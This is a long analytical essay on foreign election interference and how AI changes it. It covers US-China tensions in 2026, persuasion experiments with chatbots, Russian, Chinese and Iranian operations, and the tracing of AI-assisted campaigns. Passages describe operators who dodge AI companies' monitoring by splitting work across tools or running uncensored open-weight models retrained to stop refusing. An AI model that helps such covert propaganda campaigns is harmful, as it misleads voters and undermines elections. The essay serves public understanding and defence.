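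The National Intelligence Council did not mention American retaliation when it explained why China decided not to try to change the outcome of the 2020 presidential election, so its explanation does not support crediting this campaign. For the campaign to deter Beijing, Chinese leaders would also have needed to know about it and understand what would end it. The CIA kept its part secret and, by Reuters' account, wanted to cause confusion, which would have made it harder for them to tell which behaviour to stop.

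A second American campaign was more plainly a tit-for-tat. After Chinese officials suggested in 2020 that American soldiers had brought Covid to Wuhan, the US military used fake accounts to discourage Filipinos from trusting Chinese vaccines, according to a Reuters investigation published in June 2024. The campaign hurt Filipinos who needed vaccines and never threatened the Chinese government's hold on power. China's own influence operations continued, and they reached several American congressional races in 2022 and 2024. Neither American campaign is a clear case of interference followed by restraint.

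### Trump's accusation of July 2026

In his *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (2026), delivered on 16 July, President Trump accused China of trying to defeat him. He said that China had illicitly acquired 220 million American voter files and worked to influence the 2018 midterms and the 2020 presidential election. He read from CIA reporting that, in mid-2018, the Chinese Communist Party wanted to reduce his votes and make him resign or prevent his re-election.

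The documents the White House released supported much less than the speech claimed. Jacobson and Sherman (2026), who checked the speech for PolitiFact, noted that Trump did not distinguish what China may have planned from what analysts thought it had done. He gave no evidence of altered votes. One document described voter records from 2013 to 2021 that anyone could download from commercial websites, and China seems to have downloaded them in 2022, after the election they were supposed to have affected. The CIA material described plans that look more like lobbying. For example, China had studied which states tariffs would hurt and hoped that people in the affected industries would press Trump to change course.

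One finding in the files was more serious. Liptak's *Trump alleged China took US election data* reports that a Chinese hacking group had tracked the email accounts of Biden campaign staff in preparation for further spying. Russia's 2016 operation depended on access to campaign emails. China seems to have had some of the means for a similar leak, but there is no sign that it used them that way.

If Trump believed his whole accusation against China, the United States had ample reason to retaliate. Instead he told four agencies to investigate American officials for hiding the intelligence, and urged Congress to pass a bill requiring voters to prove their citizenship. His speech contained no call to punish Beijing, according to *Trump's fiery China allegations may threaten superpower truce*, a Reuters report carried by Aaj TV. A person familiar with Beijing's initial reading of the speech said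 it seemed to serve domestic politics. Trump described himself as the target of the interference, so gratitude for foreign help cannot explain his restraint.

China had given him a reason to be careful. According to the report Aaj TV carried, it had privately told the administration that further meetings between the two leaders would depend on good relations. Its foreign ministry called the accusation baseless and told the United States to reflect on its own behaviour, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the response as relatively restrained, a sign that Beijing wanted to protect the improvement in relations. Planning for Xi's state visit continued the next day.

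A week after the speech, reporters asked Trump whether he would raise the matter with Beijing. He said he would, but that it had happened a long time ago, and added, "We do things to them too. It's not a one-way street." Landers and Adams, who covered the exchange for PBS News Hour, also reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had not discussed election interference when he met China's foreign minister that week.

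In his remark, Trump treats interference as something both powers do and neither needs to punish. Such mutual tolerance gives neither side a reason to stop. The remark also resembles the Kremlin's usual defence, that Washington has no standing to complain.

Xi met Trump in Washington in September. *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (Holland and Brunnstrom, 2026) describes a three-day meeting that displayed personal diplomacy but brought few public breakthroughs. Trump did not publicly raise Chinese interference, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although the two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. He may have raised it in private, but other governments could see only that a president had accused a rival of the largest theft of election data in history and then received its leader for a state visit ten weeks later. If the accusation was true,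 China faced no visible consequences. If it was exaggerated, China learned that an American president might accuse it whether or not it held back, which gives it less reason to hold back.

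## What AI changes in the cost and effect of interference

AI has clearly made fake political material cheaper to produce. In experiments it changes people's opinions more than skilled human persuaders do, but nobody has shown that a foreign state has won votes this way. It is harder to tell whether states now interfere more often, because the number of known operations depends on who is looking for them.

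### What has become cheaper

Russia's 2016 operation needed a sizeable staff. According to the American indictment of February 2018, the Internet Research Agency had more than 80 employees working on American audiences by July 2016, and had departments for graphics, data analysis and search-engine optimisation. By September 2016, the wider project, which also targeted Russians and people in other countries, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

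AI can now do much of the work of interference, including translating, writing, and making pictures and video. It can also help with decisions that used to need experienced staff. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that America's adversaries have used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said such tools help foreign operatives choose audiences and work out how to be more effective. Bret Schafer, who studies influence operations at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, worried most about AI agents, which can carry out a long series of tasks with little supervision and could run a whole campaign.

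OpenAI described two such operations in October 2026. In one, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the operatives tried to place almost 100 made-up stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them. In the other, a Russian operation used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. The think tank hired real employees who did not know whom they were working for, so AI had not entirely replaced human staff.

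Few people have tried to measure how much money AI saves propagandists. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares paying people to write posts with paying them to check posts written by a language model. It estimates that using a language model saves money even if only about a quarter of its output is usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of producing content by up to 70 per cent. These figures come from a model of costs rather than any operation's accounts, and language models have improved greatly since.

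Writing speed is another rough measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) recorded how quickly champion debaters and AI systems replied to people in a text chat. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems began to reply in less than a second and averaged 294 words.

The best evidence from a real operation comes from *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, PNAS Nexus, 2025), a study of DCWeekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began using generative AI in 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. The study compares only one site before and after the change, so something else happening at the same time could explain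 part of the increase in output.

AI has done less to reduce the cost of getting people's attention. For example, RT employees allegedly sent nearly $10 million to an American media company whose commentators had large audiences, and writing was a small part of what that money bought.

Even the 2016 operation was cheap for a large state. At $1.25 million a month, the whole project cost about $15 million a year, and Moscow is very unlikely to have abandoned it for lack of a few million dollars. The saving from AI matters more to governments that have little money or few people who write well in the target's language. AI is therefore more likely to increase the number of states that can interfere than to embolden Russia, and a deal between any two rivals is less useful when more states interfere.

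### What the persuasion experiments found

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation in which the model tried to persuade them. The conversations averaged nine minutes.

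A typical conversation moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word text. Between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of its chats remained a month later.

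Models persuaded best when they filled the conversation with factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. But when the researchers told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates in three national elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of preference between the candidates, with about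 a third of it left after a month. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points after about six minutes, which Bailey and Torres calculate was roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement in 2016 and 2020.

David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect". The effects were larger among about 1,500 participants in Canada and 2,100 in Poland before those countries' 2025 elections. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that views there shifted by up to 10 points among people who opposed the chatbot's candidate, and that roughly one in ten respondents switched their voting intention. Americans may have been harder to persuade in 2024 because they already knew a great deal about Trump.

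These results are not directly comparable with Levin's estimate that a foreign intervention adds about 3 percentage points to one side's vote, because people can become more favorable to a candidate without changing their vote. For example, a Trump supporter who moves from 5 to 9 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump.

The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about a non-political subject. The AI figure is the average for the first two experiments.

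| Persuader | Shift in opinion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI lost all of its advantage over them when the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed. It had won by making about three times as many factual claims per conversation as it could under those limits. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

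AI could also get people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the same charity.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A foreign state using such conversations would have to hold them shortly before the vote or repeat them.

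### Why a feed is different from a paid conversation

Participants in these studies had agreed to take part and were paid. In the 2026 policy experiments, a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). On social media, people can scroll past a political argument in a second, and those who stop to read it will also see other people's arguments and corrections. The long, fact-heavy conversations that work best are also hard to get people to sit through, which Hackenburg and colleagues called a critical bottleneck for AI persuasion.

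A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. Suppose that 1 per cent of a state's voters talk with a foreign chatbot and one in ten of them switches sides, as in the Canadian and Polish experiments. One candidate gains 0.1 percentage points and the other loses 0.1, so the margin changes by 0.2 points, close to Trump's winning margin in Michigan in 2016. A change of that size in Michigan would have required nearly 50,000 voters willing to discuss politics with an unfamiliar chatbot for several minutes, or almost 150,000 if only a third of the effect lasted until election day.

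Reading an ordinary post takes much less effort than having a conversation, and AI-written text can still persuade. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found this in three experiments with 4,829 participants, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*. But those participants had to read the messages, whereas a state that posts on X cannot be sure that anyone will read its posts.

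View counts are poor evidence that election interference has an effect. According to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Meduza, some Russian posts before the midterms gained up to 200,000 views in their first hour and then none, with almost no likes or reposts. Bloomberg attributed the numbers to fake engagement. The operators may want to make a video look popular to real people or to impress whoever pays them.

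A foreign chatbot could also be less persuasive if voters distrust its source. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT argued against people's misconceptions about economics, it persuaded them less if they thought it was politically biased. A chatbot that voters knew to be Russian would probably persuade them even less. A label saying only that AI wrote a message has not been found to make much difference, so voters would have to learn who was behind it.

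The experiments could also understate the danger, because foreign states do not always try to change minds. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR, but an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, founder of the threat intelligence company Alethea, thought Russia's last posts before the vote were meant to provoke anger or fear and so affect who turned out. None of the experiments described here measured turnout.

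AI may also help foreign states reach more voters, because many voters now take their questions to chatbots. The morning after the fake videos of James Talarico appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false accusation when asked about it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. News organisations had not yet published much about the claim, so the chatbots had few other sources. The Russian group may not have planned this, but a voter who distrusts an unknown account on X may well trust the same claim in an answer from Google.

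The problem extends beyond breaking news. Drozdiak cites tests by CASM Technology, a research laboratory, in which AI chatbots treated falsehoods from a Russian propaganda group as legitimate in nearly 500 of 3,000 queries. Roughly half of American adults use chatbots, which gives a foreign state access to a large audience. But a false answer to one question is much weaker than the sustained argument that moved opinions in the experiments.

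### Whether AI supplies the knowledge that foreigners lack

Levin expects AI to make little difference to how often states meddle, because knowledge of which messages change votes is scarcer than the ability to produce them. The experiments suggest that AI can supply some of this knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model that predicted which reply would change a person's opinion most. Using it raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching that of a much larger commercial system. A state could use such a method without access to the most advanced American models.

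Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also show that language models make it much easier to compare ways of persuading people. They found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, giving the model personal information about the participant increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Detailed knowledge of individual voters may therefore help less than campaign consultants suggest, so an outsider would be less handicapped by lacking it.

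But the researchers could ask participants what they thought before and after each conversation. A covert operator usually sees only views, likes and replies, many of them from bots, so it has no reliable way to learn which messages worked. The researchers also chose in advance which policy or candidate the AI should argue for. A real campaign also needs the wider knowledge of voters that Levin's local partners supply, and no experiment has tested whether AI can replace those partners.

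Russian operations still pay for local knowledge. Linvill told NPR that Russia increasingly hires influencers who belong to its target audience and know how to talk to it. In Levin's terms, these influencers are minor local partners, though they want money rather than political office.

AI may even make a local partner more valuable to a foreign state. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) reports that American campaigns already use chatbots to talk with voters. A campaign has contact lists, volunteers and supporters who want to hear from it, which a foreign state with a persuasive chatbot lacks. If AI conversations do change many votes, a state could gain more by secretly helping a friendly campaign than by running its own fake accounts.

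### Moldova's election in 2025

In Moldova's September 2025 parliamentary election, President Maia Sandu's pro-European party faced rivals friendlier to Moscow. A year later, Anthropic said it had disabled accounts that used Claude to write and distribute material for Russian state media. According to Drozdiak, some of that material amplified made-up claims about Sandu before the vote.

In an undercover investigation published that month, the BBC found that AI was only one part of the effort. A Russian-funded network offered Moldovans about $170 a month to post propaganda on TikTok and Facebook, and its organisers suggested using ChatGPT to help. The BBC linked the network to Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman with his own political ambitions. It counted at least 90 TikTok accounts, whose videos had received more than 23 million views since January in a country of about 2.4 million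 people.

The recruits were cheap at $170 a month, and they had friends and followers in Moldova that a program would have lacked. AI seems to have made paid locals more productive rather than unnecessary. The network also depended on a local politician who had his own reasons to take part, as Levin's theory predicts.

Sandu's party won just over half the vote and kept its majority. Russia did not get the result it wanted, but the party might have done better without the interference. Moldova also tried hard to expose vote-buying and block illegal money, so its voters had more warning than most.

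### The American midterms of 2026

AI-made fakes appeared well before the American vote on 3 November 2026. Meduza reported that a project tracking pro-Russian bots warned in early September of videos in which fake versions of Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher told viewers not to vote for Democrats. The project attributed the videos to a Russian network called Matryoshka, which put the logos of real news organisations on its posts.

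The evidence for more advanced uses of AI was weaker. In mid-October, officials and researchers told Drozdiak they worried that foreign states might use AI to plan operations against the midterms, as they had done elsewhere. But it was not clear that any state was doing so. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies thought it likely because Russia had used the same strategy in Europe. The Talarico videos, which appeared a few days later, show that Russian operatives were using AI to make fakes, but not that AI chose the target or planned the campaign.

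American intelligence agencies saw different aims behind the foreign operations:

- **Russia** was the most active. It tried to discredit members of Congress who had supported Ukraine, and the agencies reported that it was using AI tools to spread disinformation.
- **China** concentrated on particular races that mattered to its relations with the United States.
- **Iran** tried to undermine faith in the electoral system as a whole. The fake journalists that OpenAI found wrote mostly about the war in Iran and only sometimes about American politics.

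North Korea was also trying to influence Americans, Jim Himes said in describing the classified assessment, Matishak reported. All these accounts reached the public through lawmakers or unnamed officials.

Two days before the vote, CNN described the efforts by Russia, China and Iran as "familiar", according to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026). That word fits much of what researchers saw. The accusation against Talarico closely resembled the same Russian group's 2024 accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president. The group had also been unusually quiet before it reappeared in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A group with these tools would have had little reason to go quiet if low costs alone determined how much a state interferes.

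There are some signs that interference is growing elsewhere. Linvill said the Russian operations active in the midterms had used the same methods in half a dozen European countries in the previous six months. Cheap production could explain how they covered so many elections, but so could a decision in Moscow to spend more.

The number of known interference operations is hard to compare across elections because the organizations looking for them have changed. The Trump administration closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and the intelligence community's Foreign Malign Influence Center, while AI companies have begun to publish what they find in their own users' accounts. The closures would make interference appear to fall, and the company reports would make it appear to rise, even if foreign states had changed nothing.

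An official judgement on the midterms may take a long time to reach the public. Intelligence agencies finished their classified review of the 2024 election in 2025, but its findings became public only in September 2026, when Matishak's *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (2026) reported them, citing unnamed sources. The review found influence campaigns by Russia, China and Iran but no evidence that any of them had successfully interfered in the presidential election. Such reviews usually examine what foreign states did rather than how voters responded, as the Council on Foreign Relations has pointed out, so they cannot rule out that a campaign changed some votes.

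### Gain, cost and cheap retaliation

In the model of repeated dealings, restraint depends on how the harm a state suffers from its rival's interference (h) compares with the gain from its own (g) minus the cost (c). AI has lowered c. For Russia the fall is probably small in absolute terms, because c was already low in 2016.

A small saving can still matter if mutual interference is only slightly worse for a state than mutual restraint. In the worked example, with g = 5, h = 6 and c = 0.5, a state refrains from interfering if its rival catches at least 75 per cent of its cheating. Halving the cost to 0.25 raises that figure to 95 per cent. But if h is 10, the same saving raises it only from about 20 to 23 per cent. Cheap AI therefore threatens restraint most between governments that do not much fear interference at home.

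The evidence on g, the gain from interference, is less settled. Research has not shown that ordinary AI-made fakes change more votes than older fakes did. Persuasive conversations with chatbots could raise the gain considerably if foreign states find a way to reach enough voters, but the increase would probably be uneven, because a foreign chatbot could reach Americans much more easily than Chinese or Russians. Russia's gain from interfering in the United States could then rise faster than the harm it fears from an American reply, which would give Moscow less reason to hold back.

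Cheap AI makes some threats of retaliation more believable. A government that could not have afforded to hire hundreds of people to write in a foreign language can now produce the material with a few, and its rivals know this because they use similar tools. This matters most for small states. The obstacles that stopped Washington from answering Russia in kind were political rather than financial.

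Retaliation that requires little sacrifice also shows little commitment. A government that expels diplomats or gives up trade shows its rival that it is willing to accept losses, but a burst of AI-written posts does not. AI tools also make the first attack easier, not just the reply. A rival therefore has more reason to believe a threat of retaliation but less reason to fear it, because a feud is less of a burden on both sides.

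## Whether AI-made interference can be traced

Cheap tools for retaliation are of little use to a government that does not know who interfered in its election. AI has removed some of the clues that investigators relied on in 2016, but operators who use commercial chatbots leave new evidence with the companies that run them.

### From a suspicious post to a named government

Tracing an operation usually takes five steps, and the evidence becomes harder to get at each one:

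1. **Noticing it.** A platform, researcher or voter spots something odd, such as a news site nobody has heard of or a group of accounts that only ever praise one country.
2. **Connecting the pieces.** Investigators show that separate accounts and websites belong together, for example because they post the same words at the same moment or share a server.
3. **Locating the operators.** Login addresses, phone numbers, working hours and mistakes in the language can all suggest a country.
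4. **Linking them to a government.** Someone who posts propaganda from Moscow may not work for the Kremlin. Proof usually requires payment records, intercepted messages or a human source who knows who gave the orders.
5. **Naming the government in public.** Officials have to decide whether to make an accusation and how much evidence to reveal.

The evidence about who was behind the 2016 hacks varied in strength. An online persona called Guccifer 2.0 claimed to be a lone Romanian who had broken into the Democratic National Committee. When a journalist from Motherboard asked questions in Romanian, the answers were clumsy. Two years later, an American indictment gave much better evidence. Hours before the persona's first post, someone on a Moscow server run by Russian military intelligence had searched for several of the English phrases that appeared in it. The hackers had also used the same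 cryptocurrency account to pay for a website that published stolen emails and a server involved in the hacking.

A chatbot would now correct the Romanian and supply the English phrases, but it would not hide the payments or the server. AI therefore weakens the second and third steps most. Investigators used to find networks by searching for identical posts, but a language model can word every post differently. Researchers also used to catch fake accounts by finding the stolen profile photograph elsewhere online, which does not work if AI has generated a new face.

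AI could also reduce the number of insiders who might expose an operation, for example if the work takes five people instead of 80. Lyudmila Savchuk, a former employee of the Internet Research Agency, described the troll farm to journalists in 2015, well before the 2016 American election.

### More suspects

AI lets contractors and small states run operations that once needed a large intelligence service. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial service that had used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. The service used it to write comments and to decide when each persona should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Anthropic thought the work resembled a state campaign but could not confirm that any state had paid for it.

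Finding the contractor behind an interference campaign does not identify the client, and a single firm may have several clients. An agreement between Washington and Moscow would not bind the firm's other clients. It might also give either government a reason to hire the firm, since a private company in a third country is easier to disown than an intelligence service.

### What the AI companies can see

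A company that runs a chatbot can record what its users ask for, in which language and when. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) shows how these records can help trace a campaign. The company banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian and used software that disguised their location, because OpenAI does not allow access from Russia. They also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign that they were Russian, and that instruction was itself strong evidence of their origin.

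OpenAI's investigators then examined the institute's website, which the operators had filled without using ChatGPT. Of the 36 articles they sampled, 34 had come from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name. Another text on the site called Germany's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light.

This evidence let OpenAI reach the third step but not the fourth. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" but did not name an agency or a funder. A few real people in Israel also seemed to have represented the institute, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators. Typical posts drew few views. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but those counts do not show how many followers were real or looked at the posts.

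OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) came closer to identifying a government. One group of operators posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients, and they had asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about how to keep fake accounts active. A second group used terms typical of Chinese police work, and one user called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese expression for people who flood a site with comments. OpenAI could not establish which institution that group belonged to. Most posts from both groups attracted little or no response.

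OpenAI had a commercial interest in the subject, since it depends on new data centres and the second group's wider network had attacked the company. It did acknowledge that the operators were exploiting genuine public concerns, and it found no sign that the posts had spread. But outsiders cannot see the prompts, so they have to trust the company's account of them.

Tracing also depends heavily on luck. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which described an effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

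None of these operations centered on an election, but a state could use the same methods during a campaign. It could also split the work among several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian operators who used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the finished videos, while the other company would have seen the prompts with little sign of who wanted the videos or why.

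### Models that run on the operator's own machines

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. No company can then see the prompts or cut off the user's access, and the user can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

Propagandists already use these models. The Chinese status reports that OpenAI saw referred to models running locally. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was running uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. Operators probably lose little persuasive power by switching to such models, judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a small open-source model.

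Running a model locally hides only the writing process. The operator still has to buy web addresses, open social media accounts and pay people, and careless staff still make mistakes. In 2024, researchers found that CopyCop had published articles with instructions to a chatbot left in the text.

OpenAI said it did not know why the Chinese operators in its June report had chosen American AI to write posts attacking American AI. They may have found it convenient. Whatever their reason, company disclosures probably overrepresent careless operators, because careful ones can avoid the companies' services.

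### The loss of public monitoring in the United States

Since early 2025 the Trump administration has cut back three federal bodies that traced foreign operations or warned people about them. The FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force investigated operations and, according to Lawfare, sometimes gave social media companies information they were free to ignore. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, which opened in 2022, brought together what the intelligence agencies knew. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helped state and local officials protect their systems and prepare for trouble.

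Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force on 5 February 2025, her first day in office. Her order, quoted by Michigan Public (2025), said the aim was to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end "risks of further weaponization" of prosecutors' powers. The same memorandum, excerpted on FARA.us, limited criminal charges under the law on foreign agents to conduct resembling traditional espionage. The 2024 case against two RT employees relied partly on that law. The indictment made detailed evidence of payments public, and fewer such cases will mean less evidence of this kind.

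CISA put ten regional election security advisers on leave, along with staff who worked on foreign disinformation. It later lost about 1,000 employees, more than a third of its workforce, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) found the agency largely absent from that November's elections in several states. In NOTUS's *States Are Struggling to Replace the Election Cybersecurity Infrastructure Trump Dismantled*, three state election officials said CISA had stopped providing election-specific cybersecurity support.

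In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, scaled back the Foreign Malign Influence Center and moved its main functions elsewhere in her office, ODNI. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* argued that other teams already did the same work and that the change would save at least $7 million a year. It also accused the center and its predecessors of helping the previous administration censor opponents. Its main example was that in October 2020 a predecessor office discussed with Twitter, Facebook and Google how to respond to a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop.

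Just Security's *What Just Happened?* replied that the center had never recommended censoring a source or told citizens what to believe. The center had also publicised Iranian efforts to damage Trump, which counts against the charge that it served his opponents. By law it cannot formally close until 2028, but Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Newsday that Gabbard was ending it "in all but name". He also disputed that its work was redundant.

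Some evidence supports the claim of redundancy. Two senior officials took over coordination for the 2026 midterms, and The Record reported that ODNI would keep the existing procedure for notifying people about foreign interference. In October a classified assessment still identified influence efforts by four countries, so the agencies were evidently still monitoring foreign influence. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that senior Democrats said they had better access to intelligence under Gabbard's successor, Jay Clayton.

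The system for sharing findings outside the intelligence agencies deteriorated. In October 2024 a fake video appeared to show someone destroying mail-in ballots in Pennsylvania, and federal agencies publicly blamed Russian actors the next day. In 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked how any such finding would now reach local election officials. CISA held a conference call with state officials in August, 85 days before the vote. Landers described the call on PBS as one of the agency's first broad outreach efforts of the campaign. Just before the election, according to Political Wire, CNN reported that the channels for warning election officials were at their weakest since 2016.

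### Who else attributes operations

Several other governments still publish their findings. France set up an agency for this purpose, Viginum, in 2021. In May 2025 Viginum released a study of 77 operations by Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico videos, that linked the group to a suspected Russian military intelligence officer. Sweden has a Psychological Defence Agency, and the European Union's diplomatic service publishes regular reports on foreign manipulation.

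Public attribution can come early enough to help voters. On 7 April 2025, three weeks before Canada's federal election, a Canadian task force announced that a popular account on the Chinese app WeChat was running an operation about Mark Carney, the prime minister. Intelligence linked the account to a Chinese Communist Party commission. Germany held its election in February 2025 but did not summon the Russian ambassador over interference by Storm-1516 until that December.

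Groups outside government, such as Citizen Lab and Clemson University, can fill some of the gaps by tracing operations through public evidence. They cannot intercept messages or demand bank records, so they are much better at recognising a familiar group than at proving who pays it.

### False accusations

AI makes it easier to forge evidence against a rival. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's February report described forging documents and posing as American officials to frighten critics, and someone with similar skills could forge an order from a foreign spy agency. An operator could also stage some of the evidence that companies disclose. To frame China, for example, they could write prompts in Chinese during Beijing office hours and upload an invented work report. Keeping this up for months would be difficult, and planting matching bank records or deceiving a well-placed human source would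 be even harder.

People have faked foreign interference without AI. During Alabama's 2017 Senate election, a small group of Democratic operatives made it look as if Russian accounts were following the Republican candidate, Roy Moore. *The New York Times* obtained an internal report in which the group called this an "elaborate 'false flag' operation". In October 2020, Iranian hackers sent threatening emails to American voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. US officials blamed Iran the next day, so a false identity does not always hide the sender for long.

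Experts can also accuse a state too quickly. In the same month, 51 former intelligence officials wrote that the publication of emails from Hunter Biden's laptop had the classic signs of a Russian operation. They admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement, and none has since emerged. Prosecutors later used the laptop as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial. The episode helps explain why many Republicans distrusted the official bodies that the administration went on to cut.

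In December 2024 Romania's constitutional court cancelled a presidential election after intelligence documents described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the surprise winner of the first round, and compared it to Russian methods. Weeks later the news site Snoop reported that a rival Romanian party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Prosecutors have since described Russian involvement as well, so the original suspicion may have been largely right. But the court cancelled the election before the public had a clear account of who had done what.

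Leaders may also make accusations for domestic reasons, as Konrad Adenauer did in 1953 and as Trump appeared to do in his July 2026 speech about China. Before the midterms, Warner and Jim Himes prepared in case Trump rejected the results based on an isolated or fabricated piece of intelligence. Matishak reported that they asked Clayton and the head of the CIA to be available on election day in case the president made unsupported claims. The public bodies that confirm real interference can also refute false claims of it, and when those bodies shrink, people have to rely on the word of politicians from one party or the other.

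### Better or worse than in 2016

Investigators now expose familiar operations faster than they did in 2016. The US government blamed Russia for the hacks a month before that election, but the public did not learn about the Internet Research Agency's American accounts on Facebook until September 2017. In 2026 researchers linked the Talarico videos to Storm-1516 before election day, but they knew what to look for because the group had staged similar accusations for years. A new contractor with a few staff and an AI model run on its own computers would leave researchers much less evidence to compare.

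Proving that a government is responsible has probably changed less, because it still depends mainly on tracing money, intercepting messages and using human sources. The US government has become less open about election interference since 2024, when its openness peaked. Agencies released public versions of their reviews of the 2020 and 2022 elections, as Matishak noted, but kept the 2024 review classified.

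Private knowledge of who interfered may be enough for reciprocity. A government can retaliate against Russia without showing voters its evidence, as long as Russia understands what the retaliation is for. Weak attribution is therefore a poor explanation for why the United States hasn't answered Storm-1516 in kind. Attribution is a greater obstacle when contractors or smaller states are involved, because even the intelligence agencies may not know who the client is.

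A shared attribution body could help provide public evidence. In 2017 researchers at RAND proposed an international consortium of independent experts to investigate major cyberattacks. They excluded governments from membership to make the findings more credible. A version for elections could compare records from several AI companies and social media platforms, since each sees only part of an operation. It could also publish its conclusions when a country's new leader had benefited from the interference, or contradict a leader who had falsely claimed interference.

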